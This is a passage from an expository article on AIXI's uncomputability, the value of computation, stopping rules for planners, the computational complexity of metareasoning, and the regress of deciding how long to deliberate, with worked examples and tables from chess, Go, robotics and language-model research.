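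Some values are even harder to compute. A computer with a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program will stop, could compute every limit-computable value outright. The next level contains the values that this computer could reach only through guesses that eventually settle, and stronger oracles lead to higher levels. These levels form the arithmetical hierarchy. An ordinary computer can't approach values above the limit-computable level, even with unlimited time. For this reason, Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, or it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

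### Where AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then use it to run an environment that gives a reward of 0 until the agent deviates from what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after that. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some positive weight w. AIXI would receive only zeros there and learn to expect them, so the value it calculates for its own policy would fall towards 0. But the environment fits everything AIXI has seen, so deviating always has a value of at least w. Once the value of its policy fell below w, AIXI would choose a different action from the one the program computed, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes AIXI's actions.

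Leike and Hutter note a technical exception in their 2015 paper. For any single fixed lifetime m, only finitely many histories matter, so a finite table could list AIXI's action for each. A program that looks up actions in this table counts as computable, although no general method exists for filling it in. The results for fixed lifetimes therefore concern a program that must work for any m it is given.

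Two choices determine how uncomputable AIXI is. The first is whether the agent must find the best action or may follow an ε-optimal policy, whose value is always less than ε below the best possible, for some small number ε. The second is how to define value. Some programs in AIXI's prior print percepts for a while and then print nothing more, as though the world had ended. Hutter's 2005 definition for an infinite horizon, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Their preferred definition, which they call recursive, counts every reward the agent receives.

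Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then the world continues for ever without further rewards. The iterative definition gives the first action a value of 0, so it favours the second, even though the first brings more reward. The recursive definition favours the first. The iterative definition is also harder to compute, because it depends on whether a history continues through infinitely many cycles.

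The following levels are upper bounds for agents with an infinite, discounted horizon.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with recursive value | one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI with iterative value | two levels above limit computable | one level above limit computable |

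An agent that knows its environment can use its horizon to decide when to stop calculating. It can ignore all cycles after the point where the remaining discounted rewards add up to at most ε/2, then finish the calculation in a known number of steps. AIXI can cut off the distant future in the same way, but it would still have infinitely many programs to consider for the remaining cycles.

Leike and Hutter also proved lower bounds on how hard the problem is. With iterative value, even an ε-optimal AIXI is not limit computable for some universal Turing machines. With recursive value, an ε-optimal AIXI is always limit computable, but for some universal machines it is not computable. To prove the latter, they gave a large weight to an environment in which one action earns ½ for ever and another earns 1 for ever only if a certain search succeeds. The values of the two actions differ by more than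 1/9, so an agent within 1/9 of the best value would reveal by its choice whether the search succeeds and could therefore solve the halting problem.

The bounds proved in the 2017 paper leave open whether exact AIXI with recursive value is limit computable, although the abstract states without qualification that AIXI is not. The bounds show that it is not computable and that it is at most one level above limit computable. The paper also proves a stronger lower bound for optimal agents, but the proof uses a specially constructed environment instead of AIXI's own mixture.

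### Why ties make exact choice harder

The columns of the table differ because of ties. Suppose a program produces better and better estimates of the values of two actions, and always favours the action with the higher estimate. If the true values are 0.6 and 0.5, the estimates will eventually be accurate enough that the program favours the better action from then on. If the values are 0.5001 and 0.5, this still happens, but it may take far longer. No fixed accuracy is enough for every pair of actions, because the difference between their values can be as small as you like.

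If both actions have a value of exactly 0.5, either would be fine, but the program's estimates may never show that they are tied. The first action could be ahead by 0.1, then behind by 0.01, then ahead by 0.001, and so on. Both estimates converge, but the program's choice keeps changing. A rule such as "if they tie, take the first action" doesn't help, because the program would first have to determine that the values are equal and not just very close.

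An ε-optimal agent avoids this problem. Leike and Hutter replace each value with a nearby number from a finite grid, whose points are ε/2 apart, and compare those numbers instead. There are finitely many combinations of these numbers, so the guesses about which one to use eventually stop changing. The agent can even reduce ε over time, at any computable rate, and remain limit computable. Its value then converges to the best possible.

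### Why no program can say when the guess is final

Limit computability guarantees that the guesses eventually settle, but a stopping rule would also have to identify when they have settled. No program can do this for a value that is limit computable but not computable.

Let φ(x, k) be the guesses for such a value f(x), for example the action that an ε-optimal AIXI takes after history x. Suppose a program s could take any x and name a stage s(x) after which the guess never changes. Then the following procedure would always finish:

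1. Run s to find the stage s(x).
2. Run φ up to that stage.
3. Print the guess φ(x, s(x)) and stop.

The guesses approach f(x) and never change after that stage, so the printed answer must be f(x). The procedure would therefore compute f, but we assumed that f is not computable, so s cannot exist.

The argument applies to any such s, whether it gives the earliest possible stage or a much later one. It also rules out a program that checks the guesses as they arrive and stops when the current one is certain to be final, because printing that guess would compute f. When the guesses approach a number without ever reaching it, the same argument rules out a program that can determine when the guess is within any requested distance of that number.

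This also applies to exact AIXI, although its place in the hierarchy is not fully known. AIXI's actions are not computable, so the proof applies if they are limit computable. Otherwise, no program can produce guesses that settle on them for every history, so there would be no final stage to find.

However, the proof rules out only a rule that is right about every question. A program can still recognise the final guess in some cases, just as the guess in the halting problem is final once it becomes "yes". An agent may also stop at a good guess without knowing that it is final. Its first guess may already be the best action, and even a wrong guess may be only slightly worse. The proof does not show how likely a guess is to be right or how much another hour of computing would improve it.

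The stopping problem would remain even if everything were computable. A chess program that searched the whole game tree would stop when it had finished, but a player with two minutes left on the clock has to decide when to stop long before that.

### Would AIXI ever act?

Orseau and Ring write in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that because AIXI's definition includes no limits on time or memory, an actual AIXI "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

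Hutter's definition of AIXI does not say when to stop because it does not describe a process that takes time. It assigns an action to every history, much as a mathematical function assigns an output to every input. A machine that tried to evaluate the equation literally before acting would never finish the sum over programs, so it would not get through even the first cycle.

If a machine that produces successive guesses refuses to act until it has proof that its guess is final, then after some histories it will either wait forever or accept a mistaken proof. If it acts on its latest guess when a timer runs out, it will act in every cycle, but AIXI's definition doesn't specify how to set the timer. AIXItl's cutoff t is a timer of this kind. Stuart Russell's 1995 definition of bounded optimality, which Orseau and Ring use for comparison, also includes one. Russell's agent computes for a fixed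 interval in each cycle, such as a hundredth of a second, and takes a default action if it has not chosen one by then.

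## How can a planner judge whether more thinking is worth its cost?

A planner can treat thinking the way the agent in the two-doors example treats looking, as an action that uses resources now and may lead to a better choice later. AIXI's formula does not allow for this. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1952 that a theory of rational choice should account for the resources that reasoning uses, as Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) recount in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*. AIXI has only what Good called Type I rationality, which means following decision theory no matter how many resources the reasoning uses. Type II rationality takes those resources into account.

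*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the first concrete proposals to 1968, when J. E. Matheson adapted an existing theory of the value of information to computations and Good independently suggested using the idea to control search in chess. Working programs followed in the late 1980s. Reasoning about which computations to carry out and when to stop is now called metareasoning.

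### The value of a computation

Suppose a planner has beliefs b about how much each action is worth. If it had to act now, it would take the action with the highest expected worth. A computation c, such as examining one more line of play in chess, would replace b with new beliefs b′, and a different action might then look best. The value of the computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost:

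$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

U(a) is the worth of action a, and the outer average is over the beliefs the computation might produce. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each step of a search as a decision to be valued this way. Their ideal procedure is to keep running the computation with the highest value until every available one has a negative value, and then take the action that currently looks best. Liu (1999) summarises this procedure in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*.

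For example, suppose action A is certain to be worth 5, while action B is worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 4 on average. A planner that acts at once takes A and gets 5. Suppose a calculation would reveal B's worth. With probability 0.4 the planner switches to B and gets 10, and with probability 0.6 it stays with A and gets 5. The expected result is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is 2 more than the planner gets by acting at once, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than 2.

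| Worth of A | What B may be worth | Expected result of acting now | Expected result after calculating | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 with probability 0.4, else 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 50 | 100 with probability 0.4, else 0 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 with probability 0.9, else 0 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 10 with probability 0.4, else 0 | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 with probability 0.4, else 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

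In the last row, the planner is as uncertain about B as in the first row, but no answer could make B better than A, so finding out is worthless.

The formula also needs the 0.4, a number that AIXI never uses. It is a prediction of how the planner's own calculation will turn out, so it is a very small self-model. The early programs based such predictions on statistics from earlier searches and calculations.

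### Looking only one step ahead

The value of a computation also depends on what the planner will compute afterwards. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the full value as the expected improvement from carrying out the computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Calculating this requires planning over sequences of computations, which can produce another tree as unmanageable as the first. Russell and Wefald therefore made a "single-step assumption" and valued each computation as if it were the last one before acting. The formula above makes the same assumption, and a planner that uses it follows what Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy.

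For a computation about any move other than the current favourite, Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, writes the expected benefit as

$$\int_{\alpha}^{\infty}p(x)\,(x-\alpha)\,dx$$

where α is the value of the favourite and p(x) describes how likely the other move's estimated value is to become x. Only values above α count, because only they would change the choice. In the first example α is 5, and the integral reduces to 0.4 × (10 − 5) = 2.

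In the second example, B is worth 9 if two independent checks both succeed, and 0 otherwise. Each check succeeds with probability 0.5, and A is still worth 5. At the start, B is worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 on average. One successful check raises this to 4.5, and one failed check lowers it to 0. Neither result exceeds 5, so a single check cannot change the choice. A planner using the myopic rule therefore stops immediately and takes A. But a planner that carries out both checks gets 9 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise, which averages 6.

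The planner can skip the second check if the first one fails. If each check costs c, this plan costs 1.5c on average, so it is worth following when c is below ⅔. At a cost of 0.1 per check, the plan yields an average of 5.85 after costs, compared with 5 for the myopic rule. If the first check had been run and had succeeded, the myopic rule would have correctly continued to the second, whose expected benefit would then be 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 2. The rule would also have worked if the programmer had defined the two checks as a single computation, so its performance depends on how finely the programmer divides up the work.

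Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption is "untenable in general". They used it anyway, in a program for the board game Othello.

### Early programs

The Othello program, MGSS\*, played against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time. Alpha-beta looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips only branches that cannot affect the result. MGSS\* instead repeatedly picks the search step with the highest estimated value and stops when no step is worth the time it takes. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions. Russell and Wefald report that MGSS\* soundly beat alpha-beta while expanding significantly fewer positions.

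MGSS\* generated all replies to a position at once. Russell's improved version, MGSS2, could generate one reply at a time and stop when the next one was unlikely to matter. MGSS2 played two short matches from randomly generated positions. For each match, Russell adjusted the penalty for using time until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent.

| Opponent | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions searched by MGSS2 | Positions searched by alpha-beta |
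|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Against the deeper search, MGSS2 won while examining about one sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are weak evidence of which program was stronger, but the difference in search effort is too large to be luck. The count of positions leaves out the work of deciding which position to examine next. Russell limited that work by preparing tables in advance and testing for positions whose value cannot affect the choice of move.

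Russell and Wefald also wrote DTA\*, a program that searches for low-cost routes to a goal. Prasangsit (1999), summarizing a chapter of their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, explains how it decides where to search. More search can change the choice only if it raises the estimated cost of the best route above that of the second best. DTA\* therefore starts with the part of the best route whose estimated cost is least likely to rise that far, to find out quickly if more search is futile. Russell and Wefald tested it on the 15-puzzle, in which you slide numbered tiles into order, and on planning paths for robots. *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) objects that DTA\*'s estimates cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility, which leaves the method without a solid theoretical basis.

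#### A decision in intensive care

Horvitz and colleagues studied a case where delay does harm. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has difficulty breathing, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she may suffer cardiac arrest. If her distress is mild, a ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold.

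The program calculates this probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. One exact method splits the calculation into 144 subproblems. The program starts with those it estimates will be most informative, and after each one it has an upper and a lower bound on the final answer. Horvitz and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. After 72 seconds it was about 0.25.

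This regularity lets the program estimate the value of continuing. It can predict roughly how narrow the gap between the bounds will be after another minute, but not where the new bounds will lie within the present ones. It therefore treats every position as equally likely, works out the best decision for each, averages the results and subtracts the harm done by waiting. In sample cases, the estimated probability could cross the treatment threshold well before the calculation was complete.

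The ventilator case is harder than the A and B examples because the harm from waiting is uncertain. Delay hurts the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, and the longer she waits, the less treatment can help, so the threshold moves while the program computes. Russell and Wefald's simplification, in which the loss from delay depends only on how long the computation takes, would not fit here. Horvitz and colleagues warned that estimating the value of computation during an emergency can take considerable effort, and suggested preparing rules in advance.

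### What the best stopping rule looks like

These programs approximated a best policy whose properties nobody had worked out. Hay and colleagues derived some of those properties for a planner that chooses between options by simulating them. At each step, the planner either runs one more simulation, at a penalty of c, or stops and takes the option that looks best. The best policy maximises the expected value of the final choice minus c times the number of simulations.

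Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of each computation. In the first example, perfect information about B raises the expected result by 2. If each computation costs 0.1, the best policy performs at most 20 computations on average.

In a particular case, however, the planner may run far more simulations. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either ⅓ or ⅔ of the time, with both rates equally likely at first. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds in favour of ⅔, and each failure halves them, so the planner only needs to track the number of successes minus the number of failures. If each simulation uses little enough computation, the best policy is to continue while this difference is −1, 0 or 1. Starting from 0, the next two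 simulations cancel out with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 4/9, which leaves the planner with the same reasons to continue as before. The chance of ten such pairs in a row is about 1 in 3,300, and there is no limit to how many can occur. The planner can thus use more computation on a decision than the decision could ever justify without making a mistake at any step, because the computation already used doesn't affect whether the next simulation is worthwhile.

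Other starting beliefs do put a firm limit on the number of simulations. If the second option's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each new simulation shifts the estimate less than the one before. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy then stops after at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01.

They also show that whenever the myopic rule continues, the best policy continues too, so the rule may stop too early but never too late. If the rule would stop now and in every situation that further computation could lead to, then stopping is optimal. The example with two checks doesn't meet this condition, because the rule stops at the start but would continue after one successful check. The result therefore doesn't show that stopping at the start is optimal.

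A less short-sighted "blinkered" policy considers any number of computations, as long as they all concern the same option. It would find the pair of checks on B but miss a benefit that appears only when the planner investigates two options together. In a test with 25 options and many different penalties for computation, the blinkered policy did significantly better than every other method. The myopic rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice.

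#### Why choosing simulations is not a bandit problem

UCT, the game-tree method that ρUCT extends, chooses its simulations with a formula designed for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and keeps whatever each play brings, so trying a poor machine costs money. Simulating a move, good or poor, uses only computing time. Hay and colleagues argue that a bandit formula therefore simulates unpromising moves too rarely. The formula also has no rule for when to stop, because its designers intended it for an endless series of plays.

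The best policies also differ in structure. In a standard bandit problem, the gambler can do best by scoring each machine on its own record alone and always playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues give an example where no such scores produce the best policy. The first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Learning the value of either one subtracts 0.2 from the payoff. A third option has a known worth. Solving the example for two values of the third option gives the following expected gains over choosing at once, after these deductions.

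| Worth of the known option | Gain if the planner investigates the first option first | Gain if it investigates the second option first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |

The planner should begin with the second option if the known option is worth 1 and with the first if it is worth 0, even though those two options are the same in both cases. The second option already looks best, so bad news about it is useful mainly if the planner has something good to switch to, such as the known option worth 1.

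Hay and colleagues tested their approach in 9 × 9 Go. They modified a strong program, Pachi, so that it chose which of its immediate moves to simulate by the estimated value of each simulation, and used UCT in the rest of the tree. It stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the ordinary UCT version. The advantage was greatest with a medium number of simulations per move. Stopping early led to bad moves when there were very few simulations, and saved simulations were of little use later when there were very many.

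*A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* points out that the theory covers only the choice at the root of the tree. Simulations deeper in the tree are meant to estimate a position's value, not to choose a move from it. The experimenters also had to set the value of the Go program's computing time themselves, and they found a good threshold by trying several, much as Veness and colleagues had done with the number of simulations. The program could then search less on easy moves than on hard ones.

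### Rationing a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so their developers need a way to decide when it should end. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward increases with how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and decreases with each token (a word or part of a word) used. Their models wrote 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens than models trained with an earlier method, generally with higher accuracy. A simpler approach is to stop once the current answer is likely enough to be right. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove in *OS-Pruner* that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the current answers of two unfinished chains may be equally likely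 to be right when only one chain is about to reach the correct answer. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) therefore predict both whether the current answer is right and whether a later one will be, which avoids the myopic rule's mistake. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method used an average of 41 per cent fewer tokens for one small model and 51 per cent fewer for another, without loss of accuracy. Models do much worse at dividing their effort between questions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams with a single token limit for all the questions. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, used fewer tokens on later ones and took almost no account of how many points each was worth.

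## Why is finding the best stopping rule a harder problem than the one it serves?

The exams that language models handled so badly required them to divide a limited amount of thinking between several questions, which is hard for any planner. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that this is hard even for a planner that can predict exactly how much each further minute will help. They also proved that choosing what to think about can be hard even when using the results is trivial.

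### Choosing what to compute

Their first example is a newspaper company that delivers in three cities. It has the next day's orders by midnight, and its trucks need their routes by 5 a.m. An anytime algorithm can improve the company's standard routes for each city. A function called a performance profile gives the saving in one city for each amount of computing time. Five hours of computing can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. Six hours can save 4, if all six go to the third city. The best six-hour plan is therefore not an extension of the five-hour plan. If the company followed the five-hour plan and heard at 5 a.m. that it had another hour, it would be too late to switch.

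Write f<sub>i</sub> for the profile of problem i. The planner has N steps to divide and wants a total saving of at least K, so it needs numbers N<sub>1</sub>, …, N<sub>m</sub> with

$$\sum_i N_i\le N\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i f_i(N_i)\ge K$$

This problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed division, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, the knapsack problem, which is to find a set of items with total cost at most C and total value at least V. Conitzer and Sandholm turn each item into a performance profile. For an item with cost c and value v, the profile stays at 0 for the first c steps and then rises by 1 per step until it reaches v. The planner has C + V steps and needs a saving of V. That saving takes V steps on the rising stretches, which leaves only C steps for the flat ones. The planner can therefore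 succeed only if some set of items solves the knapsack problem.

Suppose three items have costs of 3, 2 and 4 and values of 4, 3 and 5, with a cost limit of 5 and a target value of 7. The planner then has 12 steps. The first two items use all 12, with 5 flat steps and 7 rising ones. Any other pair needs at least 6 flat steps, and no single item is worth 7.

The knapsack problem is manageable when the numbers are small, and the same may be true here. Allocating steps is also easy if every profile has diminishing returns throughout, because the planner can then give each step to the problem where it helps most. But many algorithms need a set-up phase before they improve anything, and others stall until they switch to a different kind of change. The myopic rule also fails on these flat stretches.

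#### Tests for a robot

In the second problem, the planner must choose between several options and has time to evaluate only some of them. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Site A has a 1/8 chance of holding gold, worth 5; site B has a 1/2 chance of holding silver, worth 3; and site C has a 1/2 chance of holding copper, worth 2. Digging at an empty site is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. Without any tests, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average.

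The robot has five units of time for tests. Testing for silver takes three units, and testing for gold or copper takes two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15. The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because only gold could be better. Otherwise, it should test for copper. This plan is worth about 2.28 on average, compared with 2.25 for the best pair of tests fixed in advance.

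Once the robot has the test results, it only has to compare four numbers, but choosing which tests to run is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even finding the best first test is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the knapsack problem. It stays NP-hard even when each option needs at most one test, each test has two possible results, and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1.

In the third problem, the planner investigates a single question but can choose between tests. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. A mistake would destroy the robot, so it must walk away unless it is certain what the gap is. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop an object and listen, or look for a way around the gap.

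If the robot has time for one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other test can settle the question alone. If it has time for two, it should drop an object first and use the result to choose the second. That plan is worth 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 for starting with either of the other tests.

This third problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. In the proof, the tests simulate a game in which a player and a random opponent take turns. Expectimax also alternates between choices and chance events, so deciding what to compute can require its own tree search.

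These results concern the worst case. They do not rule out methods that are fast on most problems or only approximately optimal, and Conitzer and Sandholm did not mean the results as an argument against metareasoning.

### Planning when to plan

In those examples, the world doesn't change while the planner computes. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies agents whose surroundings do change, such as a Mars rover planning as a sandstorm approaches. The rover makes better decisions if it plans for longer, but the storm may damage it before it finishes planning.

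The agent's basic task is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The task is a Markov decision process, which means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Lin and colleagues build a second decision process on top of it. Each state of this metareasoning problem is a pair (s, χ), where s is the state of the world and χ is the planner's configuration, including everything in its memory. At any moment, the planner recommends an action f(s, χ). The agent can either take that action or choose a "no operation" action, written NOP, which runs the planner for one more instruction. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

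$$T^m\big((s,\chi),a,(s',\chi')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } a=f(s,\chi)\ne\text{NOP and }\chi'=\chi\\[2pt] T(s,\text{NOP},s')\cdot T^B(\chi,\chi') & \text{if } a=\text{NOP}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

T describes how the world changes, and T<sup>B</sup> describes how the planner changes. The first line covers acting, which changes the world but not the planner. The second covers thinking, which advances the planner while the world continues to change. In some problems the agent stays where it is while it thinks, and in others a wave may carry it away. AIXI's formula has no counterpart to χ.

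A solution to the metareasoning problem would tell the agent whether to think or act in every state of the world and at every stage of its planning. Lin and colleagues prove that the time needed to find one is at most polynomial in the time needed to run the planner to the end. The method in their proof is to run the planner until it stops, record every configuration it passes through, pair each one with every state of the world, and solve the resulting decision process by a standard method. For a world with 10,000 states and a planner that needs a million instructions, there would be 10 billion pairs.

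This is consistent with Conitzer and Sandholm's result because the agent here only decides whether to run one fixed planner, which is simpler than choosing among many computations. The bound is also relative to the planner's running time, which may itself be enormous.

The appendix to *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* shows that metareasoning can be as hard as planning. It adds zero-cost thinking steps to the start of a planning problem, enough for a suitable planner to finish. The best policy is to think until the plan is complete and then follow it, so computing the cost of that policy also gives the cost of the best plan.

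Despite the polynomial bound, Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". Solving the metareasoning problem takes appreciably longer than solving the planning problem, so the agent would have to decide how to divide its time between the two. Building the metareasoning problem may also require running the planner to the end, which would "defeat the purpose". There might be other ways to build it, but they aren't guaranteed to exist without further assumptions about the planner. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will move from one configuration to the next. If the agent has to learn this from experience, the problem is even harder.

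The definition also leaves out the work of choosing between making a move and running the planner, although it penalizes the agent for doing either.

### Who decides how long to decide?

If the agent did have to spend its own time on that work, it would need to decide how much of it to do. That decision would take time too, and so would deciding how long to spend on it. The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 whether decision theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox". His example was a bet on a remote digit of π, where computing the digit might cost more than the prize.

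*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the regress as a series of decision problems. The first might be how much to save for retirement. The second adds the option of deliberating about the first in various ways, the third adds methods for choosing between those ways, and so on.

The total time for such a series can be finite. If planning takes 100 seconds and each further level takes a tenth as long as the one below, all the levels together take about 111 seconds. But the total is infinite if each level takes at least as long as the one below, so it is infinite for optimal metareasoning if each level takes longer than the one it controls.

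If every level has to finish before the one below it can begin, then with infinitely many levels there would be no first computation. The agent could never start, however fast it was and however little computation each level needed. The regress is therefore vicious for an agent that must justify every decision about thinking by earlier thinking. An agent can avoid it if it is allowed to start from an unexamined rule, but that rule may be a poor one.

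#### A cheap top level

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, end the regress with a top level that takes a small, fixed amount of time. They divide the total time into

$$t=t_e+t_m+t_{mm}$$

where t<sub>e</sub> is the time spent on solving the problem, t<sub>m</sub> the time spent on planning how to solve it, and t<sub>mm</sub> the time spent on choosing the other two. In the simplest case, t<sub>m</sub> is zero and the planner only has to decide when to stop. Suppose that the value of its answer approaches 1 at a rate k, and that each second of delay costs c. The value after costs is

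$$u=1-e^{-kt_e}-c\,(t_e+t_{mm})$$

and the best time to stop is when t<sub>e</sub> = ln(k/c)/k. Horvitz and Breese give an example with k = 0.1 and t<sub>mm</sub> = 0.01 seconds. If c is 0.04, the planner should compute for 9.16 seconds and ends up with a value of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds and ends up with only 0.02.

The top level is worthwhile in this example. A planner that always computed for 9.16 seconds would end up with about −0.13 when c is 0.08, which is worse than not thinking at all. Working out the better stopping time takes 0.01 seconds, which subtracts only 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008 from the result.

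Another level could decide whether to do this calculation. If the model is accurate, skipping the calculation cannot lead to a better stopping time, so the new level could save at most 0.0008. That is a good reason to end the regress there, but it would not be if the calculation were slow. With c at 0.04, a six-second calculation would use up more than the entire gain from thinking. The argument also fails if the planner has the wrong value of k, since a further level that corrected k might be worth far more than 0.0008.

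#### Two philosophical answers

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, asks whether a complete description of an agent's options is possible. Suppose you can take either $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. You could first test the number on a computer. If you didn't know how, you could first buy a book of algorithms, and so on. Lipman looks for a set of options that already contains every way of reducing your uncertainty about the options in the set. He proves that such a set always exists, although the construction may have to continue beyond all finite levels to reach it. The agent then takes the option in the set that looks best to it.

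This answers the worry about paradox, since a theory can consistently assume that agents choose the best available way of deciding. But it doesn't provide a stopping rule. Lipman's infinite sequence is a tool for the modeler, and the agent doesn't have to think it through. The proof also doesn't show how long an agent would need to compare the options.

Thorstad doubts that such a model describes the problems that limited agents face, because each level takes much more effort to think about than the last, while the benefits soon shrink. He proposes judging each level separately. It can be reasonable to choose a quick decision method even if it leads to a bad decision. At a high enough level, the best choice may be not to deliberate at all.

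The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that an agent should simply stop at some level and settle for a satisfactory action. Thorstad objects that this doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result. An agent looking for a good enough option must also decide what counts as good enough, and it could deliberate about that too. Thorstad's answer removes the need to settle every level before acting, but a machine still needs a way to tell which levels are worth the time. Horvitz and Breese's calculation provides one for a planner whose progress follows a known curve.

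### A cheap estimate in a windy world

Lin and colleagues wanted a top level that worked without such a curve, training data or advance knowledge of the task. They chose the planner BRTDP, which simulates trips to the goal and keeps upper and lower bounds on the cost of each action. With a suitable starting estimate, the upper bounds never rise as the planner runs. It recommends the action with the lowest upper bound.

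To judge whether to continue planning, the agent looks at how far each upper bound fell in the last round and assumes that the next fall will be no larger. It also makes the myopic assumption that the next round will be its last.

Suppose the upper bounds for two actions are 20 and 21, and that they fell by 2 and 6 in the last round. One version of the method assumes that each bound will next fall by the same fraction ρ of its last fall, with ρ equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The new bounds will be 20 − 2ρ and 21 − 6ρ, so the second action will have the lower, and therefore better, bound if ρ is above ¼. If the agent acts now, it takes the first action, whose expected new bound is 19. If it thinks first, it can take whichever action then has the lower bound, and that bound averages 17.875. Thinking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 1.125 and the world doesn't change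 in the meantime. A second version treats the two falls as independent.

The calculation takes time proportional to the number of actions, so using it as the top level requires little compute. But it relies on a single previous fall in the bounds, and its assumptions may be wrong.

#### The tests

Lin and colleagues tested both versions against three simpler rules on grids of 100 × 100 cells, where winds affect the agent's movements. Under the first rule, the agent plans for a fixed number of rounds at the start and never again. Under the second, it plans with a fixed probability in each cell. Under the third, it plans only when it has no record of how the bounds have changed in its current cell. The agent made 1,000 trips to the goal with each method under each set of conditions.

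To measure how much metareasoning could help, they defined the "metareasoning gap" as the expected cost of following the agent's crude initial policy divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. Calculating the second cost would require solving the metareasoning problem, so they replaced it with the cost of the best plan for an agent with no planning cost. This gives an upper bound on the gap. The last column of the table describes the version that assumes the bounds fall together.

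| Conditions | Cost of the initial policy | Cost of the best plan | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, different costs of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 | Beat all the simpler rules |
| Random winds, different costs of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 | Beat all the simpler rules |
| Thinking and acting very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 | Did well |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 | Little gain |
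| The same, with an extra wind towards the goal | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 | Much better than without the extra wind |

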